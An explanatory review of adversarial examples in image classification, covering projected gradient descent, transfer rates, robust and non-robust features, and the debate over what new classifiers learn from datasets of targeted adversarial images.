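# Non-transferable adversarial examples and what new classifiers can learn from them

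## Adversarial examples, transfer and two kinds of feature

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. People usually can't see the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found one close to every image they tried, on every network they studied. They also found that an image built to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer.

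Two papers drew seemingly opposite lessons from this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the small changes contain real patterns of the wrong class that people cannot see but a new classifier can learn from. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied with adversarial examples that fool one classifier and hardly any other. A new classifier does not learn such patterns from these examples.

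### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of pixel values x, outputs a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, frog and plane, each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss L(f, x, y) measures how badly classifier f does on image x when the label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that f assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

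Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters while the images stay fixed, whereas an attack changes the image and keeps the parameters fixed. The attacker first computes the input gradient, ∇ₓL(f, x, y), a list of 3,072 slopes that show how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The backpropagation routine used to train the network also computes this gradient, with little computation.

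*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, w·x, to explain why invisible changes can have a large effect. If x has n entries and the weights have average size m, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255, the score moves by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply, and a one-step attack based on that idea, which adds ε times the sign of the input gradient, worked on a wide range of models. Linearity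 is not a full explanation, though, because less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, as Ilyas and colleagues point out.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who only wants a mistake, any mistake, runs an untargeted attack. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong answer. Given an image x of original class y, a target class t and a budget ε, a targeted adversarial example is an image x′ such that

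‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = t.

In one demonstration Szegedy and colleagues altered an assortment of photographs so that a well-known network, AlexNet, labelled all of them "ostrich".

The budget has to specify a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation x′ − x. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within budget form the ε-ball around x.

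Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches that ball in small steps:

1. Start at the original image, x₀ = x, or at a random point in the ε-ball around it.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the target class, gₜ = ∇ₓL(f, xₜ, t).
3. Step against the gradient, so that the loss for the target class falls. In the L∞ version the step is xₜ − α·sign(gₜ), which moves every pixel value by the same amount α. In the L2 version it is xₜ − α·gₜ/‖gₜ‖₂, a move of total length α in which the pixels with the steepest slopes take the largest share.
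4. Project the result back onto the ε-ball. For L∞ this means clipping: any pixel value more than ε away from its original goes back to exactly ε away. For L2, if the perturbation has become longer than ε, shrink the whole of it by the factor ε/‖x′ − x‖₂. Then clip all pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the last image.

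An untargeted attack uses the loss for the correct label and steps up the gradient instead of down.

The attack settings differ between papers, which matters when comparing results. Nakkiran ran 10 steps, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 for L∞, and with ε = 2.5 and α = 0.5 for L2. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used only L2, with ε = 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps. Nakkiran's L2 budget was therefore five times as large. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, it changes each by between 11 and 12 brightness levels, compared with about 2 for a budget of 0.5.

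Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. For each of a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points in the ball and compared where the runs ended. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The end points, however, were far apart, at nearly right angles to one another as seen from the original image. The ball around a single image therefore holds many quite different perturbations that fool the model about equally well. A run of PGD returns just one of them, and its features may not be shared by all the others.

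### What counts as transfer

To measure transfer, one builds adversarial examples against one classifier, the attacked model, and shows them unaltered to a new classifier trained separately for the same task. (The attack literature often calls these the surrogate and the victim.) There are two ways of scoring the outcome:

- any wrong label: the share of adversarial examples for which the new classifier's answer is not y;
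- the same target label: the share for which its answer is t.

Adversarial images can transfer far more often when any wrong label counts than when a specific one is required. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Untargeted adversarial images made for one network were mislabelled by another in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Targeted images always received the intended label from the network they were made for, but received it from another network in only 0% to 4% of cases. The perturbations were large, averaging about 23 brightness levels per pixel value.

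Newer architectures show the same gap at a lower level. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against a ResNet-50, a common image network, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The untargeted attack caused errors an average of 6.2% of the time on three networks of other designs. The targeted attack never reached its target on those three networks, though it did so 99.4% of the time on the ResNet-50.

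Target labels transfer more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18, a smaller relative of that network, and tested the examples on a freshly trained copy of the same design. The copy predicted PGD's target label 52.1% of the time for L∞ attacks and 82.5% for L2. The shared design and the smaller number of classes probably each explain some of the difference from ImageNet. A classifier that picked its wrong answers at random would hit the target one time in nine with ten classes, but only one time in 999 with a thousand.

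The same-target rate is better evidence of what a perturbation contains than the any-wrong-label rate. If an attack pushes a dog towards "frog" and a new classifier answers "cat", the attack has changed the new classifier's answer, but there is no sign that the image contains frog features. A large perturbation can also degrade the image for every model at once, so Wang, Zheng and their co-authors distrust any-wrong-label rates at large perturbation budgets. Ilyas and colleagues report both rates. Their main transfer result counts any wrong label, and an appendix repeats it with target labels, at Nakkiran's suggestion.

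The measured transfer rate also depends on which images are counted. If the new classifier already mislabels the original photograph, its error on the adversarial version can't be credited to the attack. Liu and his co-authors therefore kept only images that all their networks classified correctly beforehand. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also conditions on the attack's success, defining the transfer rate as the probability that an adversarial image fools the new classifier given that it fools the attacked model. Suppose an attack fools the attacked model on 60% of images, and half of those also fool the new classifier. The joint rate is 30%, but the conditional rate is 50%, and only the conditional rate measures transfer separately from the strength of the attack.

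An attack can become better at fooling the model it targets while transferring less well to others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared the one-step sign attack with its many-step version, using a ResNet-50 as the attacked model. The one-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and a VGG-16 54.6% of the time. The many-step version fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but the VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. A plausible explanation is that the extra steps fit the perturbation to quirks of the attacked model that other models do not share.

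Adversarial examples do not necessarily transfer between two models, even when both are accurate on the same task and neither is robust. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a modified set of handwritten digits, on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

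Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than the everyday sense of a tail or a pair of ears. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a real number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the whole data distribution. (Above, f stood for a classifier; here it stands for a feature.) How furry an image looks is a feature, and so is any weighted sum of its pixels. They state their definitions for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. In the examples here, +1 is planes and −1 is dogs.

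A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it goes along with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

Blueness is an example of a useful feature. Photographs of planes tend to contain a lot of sky, so f(x) tends to be positive when y is +1 and negative when y is −1. Furriness is also useful if its sign is reversed.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still goes along with the label after an adversary has done the worst the budget allows to every image:

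E[inf over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ.

For each image, the infimum is the feature's lowest agreement with the label under any permitted perturbation δ. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but does not satisfy the robust condition for any γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that the robust usefulness of a linear feature equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to ε. For a feature that averages pixel values, with an L∞ budget, the penalty is ε divided by the standard deviation of that average across images. As an example with invented but reasonable numbers, suppose ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the average blueness of an image has a usefulness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across the dataset.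 The penalty is 0.031/0.2, or about 0.16, which leaves a robust usefulness of about 0.34. Blueness is therefore a robust feature, because an attacker can shift it a little but cannot reverse what it indicates.

A checkerboard feature averages the pixel values with alternating plus and minus signs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so this average hardly varies. Its standard deviation might be 0.005, which makes the penalty about 6.3. If planes and dogs differ enough in fine texture to give the feature the same usefulness of 0.5, its robust usefulness is about −5.8. Adding a checkerboard too faint to notice is then enough to make every plane score like a dog. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which extends the definitions to more than two classes, notes that features of this kind tend to look like noise when isolated in an image.

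Ordinary training does not favour either kind of feature. In Ilyas and colleagues' model, a classifier adds up weighted features and outputs the sign of the total, and the training loss depends only on how well that total agrees with the labels. Blueness and the checkerboard are equally useful, so they are equally worth learning, although people prefer blueness because they can see it.

Nakkiran calls this definition of non-robust features vacuous because every data distribution has them under it, so finding some reveals nothing about the structure of the data. He argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole distribution, so whether a distribution has non-robust features depends on which functions count as features.

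Goh found a different flaw in the definition, which appears when blueness is added to a checkerboard feature unrelated to the label and the sum is rescaled. With the numbers above, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.35 and a robust usefulness of about −4, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the blueness. Ilyas and his co-authors accept that their definition includes such mixtures. They reply that their experiments rule them out, because an attack would flip only the useless checkerboard part, and a classifier trained on the resulting images could not have learned to recognise ordinary ones, whereas theirs did. That seems a fair defence of the experiments, but it doesn't fix the definition. "Non-robust feature" still works as a name for a predictive pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, as long as nobody treats it as a property of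 the data alone.

### Two meanings of "learning features"

In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues say that making adversarial examples non-transferable also "prevents new classifiers from learning features from that dataset". The dataset consists of adversarial images, each labelled with its target class, which a fixed rule determines from the original class. For instance, every dog image is perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog".

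A new classifier that trains on these images can connect the label "frog" with either the hidden pattern or the visible dog. If it learns whatever frog-like pattern the attack has hidden in the perturbation, it will recognise ordinary frogs and do well on ordinary test images scored by their correct labels (true-label accuracy). If it learns the visible dog, it will call ordinary dogs frogs and do well only when every test label is moved on by one class to match the training set (shifted-label accuracy). Either way it learns features from the dataset, because the shape of a dog and a hidden texture are both features in the sense defined above.

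Nakkiran's experiments suggest that a new classifier trained on non-transferable adversarial examples can't learn the patterns hidden in the perturbations, but can clearly still learn the content visible in the images.

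## What projected gradient descent leaks into a dataset

In section 3.2 of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every image in a training set towards a wrong class, labelled it as that class, and discarded the original. To a person, nearly every label in the resulting dataset looks wrong. New classifiers trained only on this dataset still recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. The attack must therefore have added information about the target classes to the images, which is what "leakage" means here. Researchers have since argued over what kind of pattern leaks, and whether it is a property of the data or only of the attacked model.

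### The random-target and fixed-shift datasets

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the correctly labelled training set. This is the attacked model, a ResNet-50.
2. For each training image x of class y, choose a target class t. For the random-target dataset, draw t at random from all the classes. For the fixed-shift dataset, take the next class in order, t = (y + 1) mod C, where C is the number of classes and the last class wraps round to the first.
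3. Run targeted PGD against the attacked model, starting at x and aiming at t. Call the result x′.
4. Store the pair (x′, t) and discard the original label.
5. Train a new classifier from a fresh start on the stored pairs alone. Test it on ordinary test images, scored by their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, with the L2 budget of 0.5 described above, and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Restricted ImageNet's images are larger, and its L2 budget was 3.

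True-label accuracy came out as follows:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-shift dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because "dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test set keeps those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither adversarial dataset encourages that answer, since the random targets are even across classes and the fixed shift moves all the dog images to another label. Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, and most later work uses them.

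When labels are drawn at random from all ten classes, about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its correct label. A dog image is still equally likely to carry each of the ten labels, so the visible dog doesn't help predict its label.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked that the result did not depend on a test set researchers had used for years. They tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images on which most classifiers score lower. The random-target classifier scored 55% and the fixed-shift classifier 44%, both higher than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets would predict.

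A related procedure leaked more than PGD. For each example, Ilyas and colleagues altered a training image until the attacked model's last hidden layer responded much as it did to a second, unrelated image, then gave the altered image the second image's label. A new classifier trained on these images reached 87.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The comparison is loose, because this procedure had no fixed perturbation budget and copied the model's whole response to a particular image, whereas PGD only pushes towards a class.

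Accuracy on ordinary images is evidence about the perturbations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if PGD only changed features that predict nothing on natural images, a new classifier would learn to rely on those features and then fail on the test set. They also used this argument against Goh's mixed features. The accuracies in the table show that not all of PGD's perturbations are of that kind. Some may be, and Engstrom and colleagues say that they never meant to claim otherwise.

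### Why the fixed shift is the stricter test

A new classifier could score well on the random-target dataset because PGD slightly strengthened ordinary, visible features of the target class and the classifier learned them. Those features would be robust, so the experiment would provide little evidence about hidden patterns.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single feature f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The label is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and the budget lets an attacker move f by 0.1. The feature is robust because a shift that small cannot turn 1 into −1.

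With random targets, half the cats are labeled "cat" and half "dog", so before the attack the average of t·f(x) is 0. The attack moves f by 0.1 towards the target on every image, which raises the average to 0.1. This signal is weak, but nothing in the dataset contradicts it. A classifier can learn from it that a higher f means "cat", and it will then do well on ordinary cats, for which f is 1.

With a fixed shift, every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat". The average of t·f(x) starts at −1, and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so a classifier that learns from f will label ordinary cats "dog". Robust features therefore lower true-label accuracy in the fixed-shift dataset, and only features that the attack has reversed can raise it.

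Ilyas and colleagues state the aim of both constructions in the notation of their two-class model. For a feature f that is useful but not robust, both datasets should have

E[t·f(x′)] > 0.

For a robustly useful feature, the same average should be close to zero in the random-target dataset and below zero in the fixed-shift dataset. Features that are useless on the original data can take any value in the fixed-shift dataset, because they can't help on ordinary test images. PGD only approximates these conditions, because nobody has a list of all the features and the attacked model has to be used instead.

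Because the shift is fixed, a classifier that learned only the visible objects would have a true-label accuracy near zero, well below the 10% that guessing achieves. The 43.7% should be compared with that near-zero baseline.

In appendix D.6, Ilyas and colleagues report that the fixed-shift classifier predicted the true label for 43.7% of test images, the shifted label for 16.2%, and some other label for the remaining 40%. So it had relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible objects.

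They then repeated the experiment, this time attacking an adversarially trained model. Adversarial training uses perturbed images with their correct labels, which discourages a classifier from using any feature that a small perturbation can reverse. This model kept 70.9% accuracy under attack at the same budget of 0.5, so PGD usually failed to change its answer. A new classifier trained on the resulting fixed-shift dataset learned to label dogs as frogs, with a true-label accuracy of 5.8% and a shifted-label accuracy of 65.5%.

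The second run is a useful control. Its images look much the same to a person and its labels follow the same rule, but the outcome reverses when the perturbations come from a model that ignores non-robust features. The 43.7% is therefore hard to attribute to the labelling rule or an oddity of training, and must come from what PGD finds in a standard model.

Engstrom and colleagues use the same figures to answer Nakkiran, who had described the result as leakage from PGD. They argue that if PGD leaked only a little of the hidden pattern, the new classifier would still rely mainly on the visible objects. It did not, so they conclude that the leakage must be strong. That seems right for this attack. But 100 steps of PGD drive the attacked model to a confident answer, and the hidden pattern may well be stronger in these images than in any natural photograph. The preference for the hidden pattern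 in appendix D.6 may therefore overstate how much a classifier relies on such patterns when it trains on ordinary data.

### How much of the leak is robust

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from robust features alone. He trained a linear model to be robust on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one for each class, as features. Each is a weighted sum of pixel values, fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x. Because the features are linear, he could certify their robustness without running attacks.

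Ilyas and colleagues had defined robust features only for two classes, so Goh proposed two definitions for ten. A feature is robust under the first if it remains useful for at least one class after the worst L2 perturbation of size 0.25, and under the second if it comes from a model whose predictions stay constant within that distance for at least 80% of test images. His ten features met both definitions.

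He then trained a linear classifier on only these ten numbers, once for each adversarial dataset, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target dataset and 6.81% after training on the fixed-shift dataset; chance is 10%. Robust features therefore leak into the random-target images, and they push a classifier trained on the fixed-shift images below chance, as expected from the cat-and-dog example.

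Goh describes the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the two figures come from different datasets. Goh tested on CIFAR-10, for which Ilyas and colleagues report a random-target accuracy of 63.3%. Their 87.9% is for Restricted ImageNet. The robust features therefore reach more than a third of the full accuracy, not about a quarter. Counting only the gain over guessing is fairer, and gives 13.5 points out of 53.3, or about a quarter. Even this is a rough guide, because accuracies from different features can't simply be added together.

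Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a deep network might extract robust features that a linear model cannot. But the figure could also be too high. He certified his features against perturbations of 0.25, while PGD had a budget of 0.5, so some features he counted as robust may not have been robust to the attack.

An appendix result from Ilyas and colleagues gives a rough check with deep networks. They built the random-target dataset with the adversarially trained model, and a new classifier trained on it reached 25.2% test accuracy. Almost all of that should come from robust features, because the attacked model uses few others. The result is encouragingly close to Goh's 23.5%, but the match is partly luck, because test accuracy fell as training went on and 25.2% is the value at the end. Ilyas and colleagues could not fairly choose a better stopping point, because any images held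 out from the adversarial dataset carry the same misleading labels.

Robust leakage therefore weakens the random-target experiment but not the fixed-shift one. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-shift accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that possible robust leakage was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-shift dataset.

### Learning from a model's errors

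Wallace (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, arguing that the perturbations are not needed. On his account, the new classifier learns from the attacked model's errors, which carry information about that model.

His main experiment uses unperturbed images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training set), and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then relabelled all 50,000 training images with this model's predictions and deleted every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

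Wallace calls this a form of distillation, the practice of training a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. Distillation normally uses all of the old model's answers, right and wrong, but Wallace argues that the wrong answers alone can be enough.

The images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a small network to 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and had it label the training images of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The labels make no sense to a person. For example, the network labeled one dress an "8". A new network trained on these images and labels scored 91.04% on real handwritten digits. The score rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the clothing images to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST.

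He also built a toy case with adversarial examples. He scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 in each direction so that the network changed its answer, and trained a second network on the moved points with their wrong labels. The second network gave the original label to 23 of the 32 original points, where guessing would get about 16. Because the labels were random, no feature of the data could predict them, and the second network had instead recovered the first network's boundary between the classes.

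Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this but dispute the interpretation. Their results hold even when the new classifier has a different architecture from the attacked model, so it must be copying which features that model uses, as they first claimed, rather than its weights. They apply the same reading to Wallace's mislabelled photographs. A half-trained model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new model that trains on this image learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Copying the old model's features helps the new model only if those features generalise.

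They also doubt that imitation alone can explain the result. A few labelled points can determine a linear classifier, but a deep network is far more flexible, and they cite earlier work that failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. They add that the labels in Nakkiran's non-transferable dataset also match the attacked model's predictions, but a new classifier trained on that dataset does not recover the model.

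In Wallace's mislabelled photographs, the model chooses the labels and the pixels are unchanged. In the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, chance or a fixed rule determines the labels, so the model affects only the pixels. Anyone could write down the fixed-shift labels without a trained model, and without perturbations that dataset would teach a classifier only to call dogs frogs. A model's errors can therefore teach a new classifier without any perturbation, as in Wallace's dataset, but the perturbations are still necessary in the fixed-shift experiment.

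A recent result on fine-tuning fits the distillation picture. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes a ResNet-18, already trained on CIFAR-10, that was trained for 20 more epochs on only its own adversarial examples with their wrong labels. Its test accuracy did not fall. The model already predicted these thousands of wrong labels, so it had little to change. This result is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than the fixed-shift experiment, in which the new classifier starts with no knowledge.

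### A perturbation as a sum of training images

Neither side of this exchange had a mathematical explanation of how a faint perturbation could carry so much information. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives one for a simple kind of network.

Their classifier separates two classes, with labels +1 and −1. It takes an input x with d values, passes it through one layer of m hidden neurons, and adds up the results:

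f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(⟨vᵢ, x⟩ + aᵢ).

Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the pixels, ⟨vᵢ, x⟩, and adds a constant aᵢ. The function φ is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The theory also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Training adjusts vᵢ and aᵢ but leaves the output weights αᵢ at their random starting values. The attack takes a single step of length ε along the input gradient.

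The argument is easiest to follow with the simplest loss, one that rewards the network in direct proportion to y·f(x):

1. Training adds images to the weights. Each training image xₖ pushes the weights of every neuron it activates in the direction yₖαᵢxₖ. After training for a time T on N images, vᵢ has therefore moved by αᵢT/N times a sum of training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.
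2. In a very wide network each neuron moves only slightly, so hardly any neuron that was off for a given image comes on, or the reverse. Theorists call this lazy training. It lets one treat the pattern of active neurons as fixed from the start.
3. The attack reads the images back out. The input gradient at an image xₙ is the sum of αᵢvᵢ over the neurons that xₙ activates, and each vᵢ now contains training images. The factor αᵢ enters twice, once from training and once from the gradient, so its sign drops out and the neurons' contributions reinforce one another.

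The perturbation rₙ of image xₙ is then parallel to

(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ.

For an ordinary ReLU, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron is active on both images. This probability is always positive and is larger for images that resemble each other. The remainder ξₙ comes from the random starting weights. Its length stays roughly constant, while the sum can grow in proportion to T√d, so the match improves with longer training and larger images.

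The perturbation adds up the training images of the target class, subtracts those of the other class, and gives extra weight to images like the one under attack. Kumano and colleagues conclude that a single perturbation can contain information about the entire training set. If the training images are all at right angles to one another, none of them cancels in the sum and no information is lost. CIFAR-10 can't meet this condition exactly, because it has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, and a space of 3,072 dimensions allows at most 3,072 directions at right angles. For real data the perturbation is more like a blurred difference between the classes, which may be all that a classifier needs.

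### When a new classifier succeeds

The same formula shows how a new classifier can learn from images with random labels. Training multiplies each input by its label before adding it to the weights. A perturbation towards +1 contains the class difference with a plus sign, and one towards −1 contains it with a minus sign. Multiplying by the labels makes both point the same way, so they add up over the dataset. The original images get random signs, so their average over N images shrinks as 1/√N, and with enough images the class difference dominates.

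Kumano and colleagues turn this into a theorem about when the new classifier g gives the same answer as the attacked model f on an input z. They first take the case where g trains on the perturbations alone, without the images. The theorem uses a simplified version of each network's output:

- f̂(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) ⟨xₙ, z⟩
- ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩

Both are weighted votes in which each training image votes for its own class, more strongly the more it resembles z. With high probability the two networks agree on z if three conditions hold:

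- |f̂(z)| is larger than a quantity of order 1 + 1/T_f, where T_f is the attacked model's training time;
- |ĝ(z)| is larger than a quantity of order 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N), where T_g is the new classifier's training time;
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The first two conditions require z to lie well away from each network's boundary between the classes. The last condition is most likely to hold when z resembles the training images of one class and not those of the other. An input that resembles half of each class may not meet this condition.

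If the budget grows in proportion to √d, as it roughly does in practice, the left sides of the first two conditions grow in proportion to d and the right sides do not, so larger images always make success more likely. A larger budget, more training images and longer training each shrink part of the right-hand side but not all of it, so none of them is enough alone. When g trains on whole perturbed images, as in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the original images add a term of order d/√N to the second condition, and g needs more examples to average them out.

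The predictions held up in small experiments. On artificial data with two overlapping clouds of points, 100 input values and 1,000 training points, agreement between the two networks improved as the number of input values grew, and a hidden layer of about 100 neurons was wide enough. When the perturbation budget was zero and the training data were whole images, the second network stayed at about 50%, which is chance for two classes. This supports the view that the second network learns from the perturbations in these datasets.

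Kumano and colleagues' theorem establishes that two models agree. It doesn't address whether the attacked model is right, so it is, strictly speaking, a theorem about distillation. An experiment in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), illustrates this. They trained a network on 1,000 inputs of pure noise, each with 10,000 values and a random label. They then used this network to perturb 10,000 new noise inputs toward random target labels, and trained a second network on the perturbed inputs. The second network gave 99% of the original 1,000 inputs their original labels, although it had never seen them. Without the perturbations, it scored 50%.

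That dataset had no real classes, so the perturbations encoded labels that the first network had memorised. Wallace had shown the same thing on a small scale with 32 points. Success at learning from perturbations therefore does not prove that the patterns in them help classify new images. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the proof comes from the test set. The attacked model never trained on those photographs, and memorised labels would be of little use on them.

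### Where the theory stops and the 77% comes from

Most of the theory's restrictions concern the network. It has two layers and two classes, and its required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that square alone is more than nine million. The theory also assumes a one-step attack, whereas PGD takes many steps. A network this shallow stores the training images more or less as they are. Deep networks build more abstract features, which attacks presumably exploit, but the theory does not cover deep networks. Kumano and colleagues also don't try to determine whether the patterns in a perturbation are robust or non-robust, so we can't tell from their theorems how much of the leak is the kind Goh measured.

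The main theorems also assume random targets, though a more general version in the appendix allows any choice of targets. When every label is flipped, which is the two-class version of the fixed shift, the earlier paper explains the result only by also assuming that each image splits into a robust and a non-robust part and that standard classifiers use only the non-robust part. That is close to assuming what Ilyas and colleagues set out to show. The theory is therefore strongest for the random-target experiment, which is weaker evidence than the fixed-shift experiment.

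The earlier paper's theorems required training images nearly at right angles to one another, unlimited training time, and a budget that shrinks as the training set grows. The later paper drops all three requirements but assumes a wide network instead.

The accuracy that Kumano and colleagues quote for CIFAR-10, 77%, comes from the earlier paper's experiments with a WideResNet-28-10. This is a deep network of a standard design, and neither paper's theory applies to it. Random targets in these experiments never coincided with the original class, so the visible object was, if anything, a slight clue against the assigned label. The results on ordinary images were:

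| Dataset | L2, random-target | L2, fixed-shift | L∞, random-target | L∞, fixed-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

With the same L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the fixed-shift accuracy is almost identical to the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues found. The random-target accuracy is 14 points higher than theirs, probably because the network and training settings differ. The agreement on the fixed-shift test, the stricter of the two, is reassuring, as is the result for L∞ attacks, which Ilyas and colleagues had not tried.

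Kumano and colleagues also tried an attack that could change a limited number of pixels by any amount. With 150 pixels on CIFAR-10, new classifiers reached 54.9% accuracy with random targets and 16.8% with the fixed shift. With 10 pixels on MNIST, accuracy with the fixed shift was 0.71%. A score so far below chance suggests that the new classifier learned to match the visible digits to their shifted labels. Whether a new classifier learns the hidden pattern or the visible content evidently depends on the dataset and the attack.

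Kumano and colleagues then removed the visible content by adding perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. This also rules out a small possibility in the original experiments, that a frog photograph labelled "horse" had a horse in the background. New classifiers trained on the perturbed noise scored between 26% and 33% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that noise is too unlike natural photographs for a classifier to apply what it learns from one to the other. So for CIFAR-10 there is good evidence that a new classifier can learn from perturbations added to photographs, but none yet that it can learn from perturbations alone.

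### How the leak depends on the budget

In the most recent follow-up, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) question whether every PGD example leaks. They repeated the random-target and fixed-shift experiments and again found that new classifiers scored well above chance on ordinary images. They then sorted the adversarial examples by whether the perturbation had changed features of the data or had only exploited a blind spot in one model. They call examples of the second kind "adversarial bugs".

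Their test uses four more networks, designed and trained like the attacked model but started from different random weights. They average the four networks' outputs on the original image and on its adversarial version. If the average hardly changes, the perturbation has exploited something peculiar to the attacked model. If it changes as much as it would between an ordinary image of the original class and one of the target class, the perturbation has changed features that all the networks use. The method assumes that networks trained the same way end up with similar boundaries, and Crawford and colleagues warn that this may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

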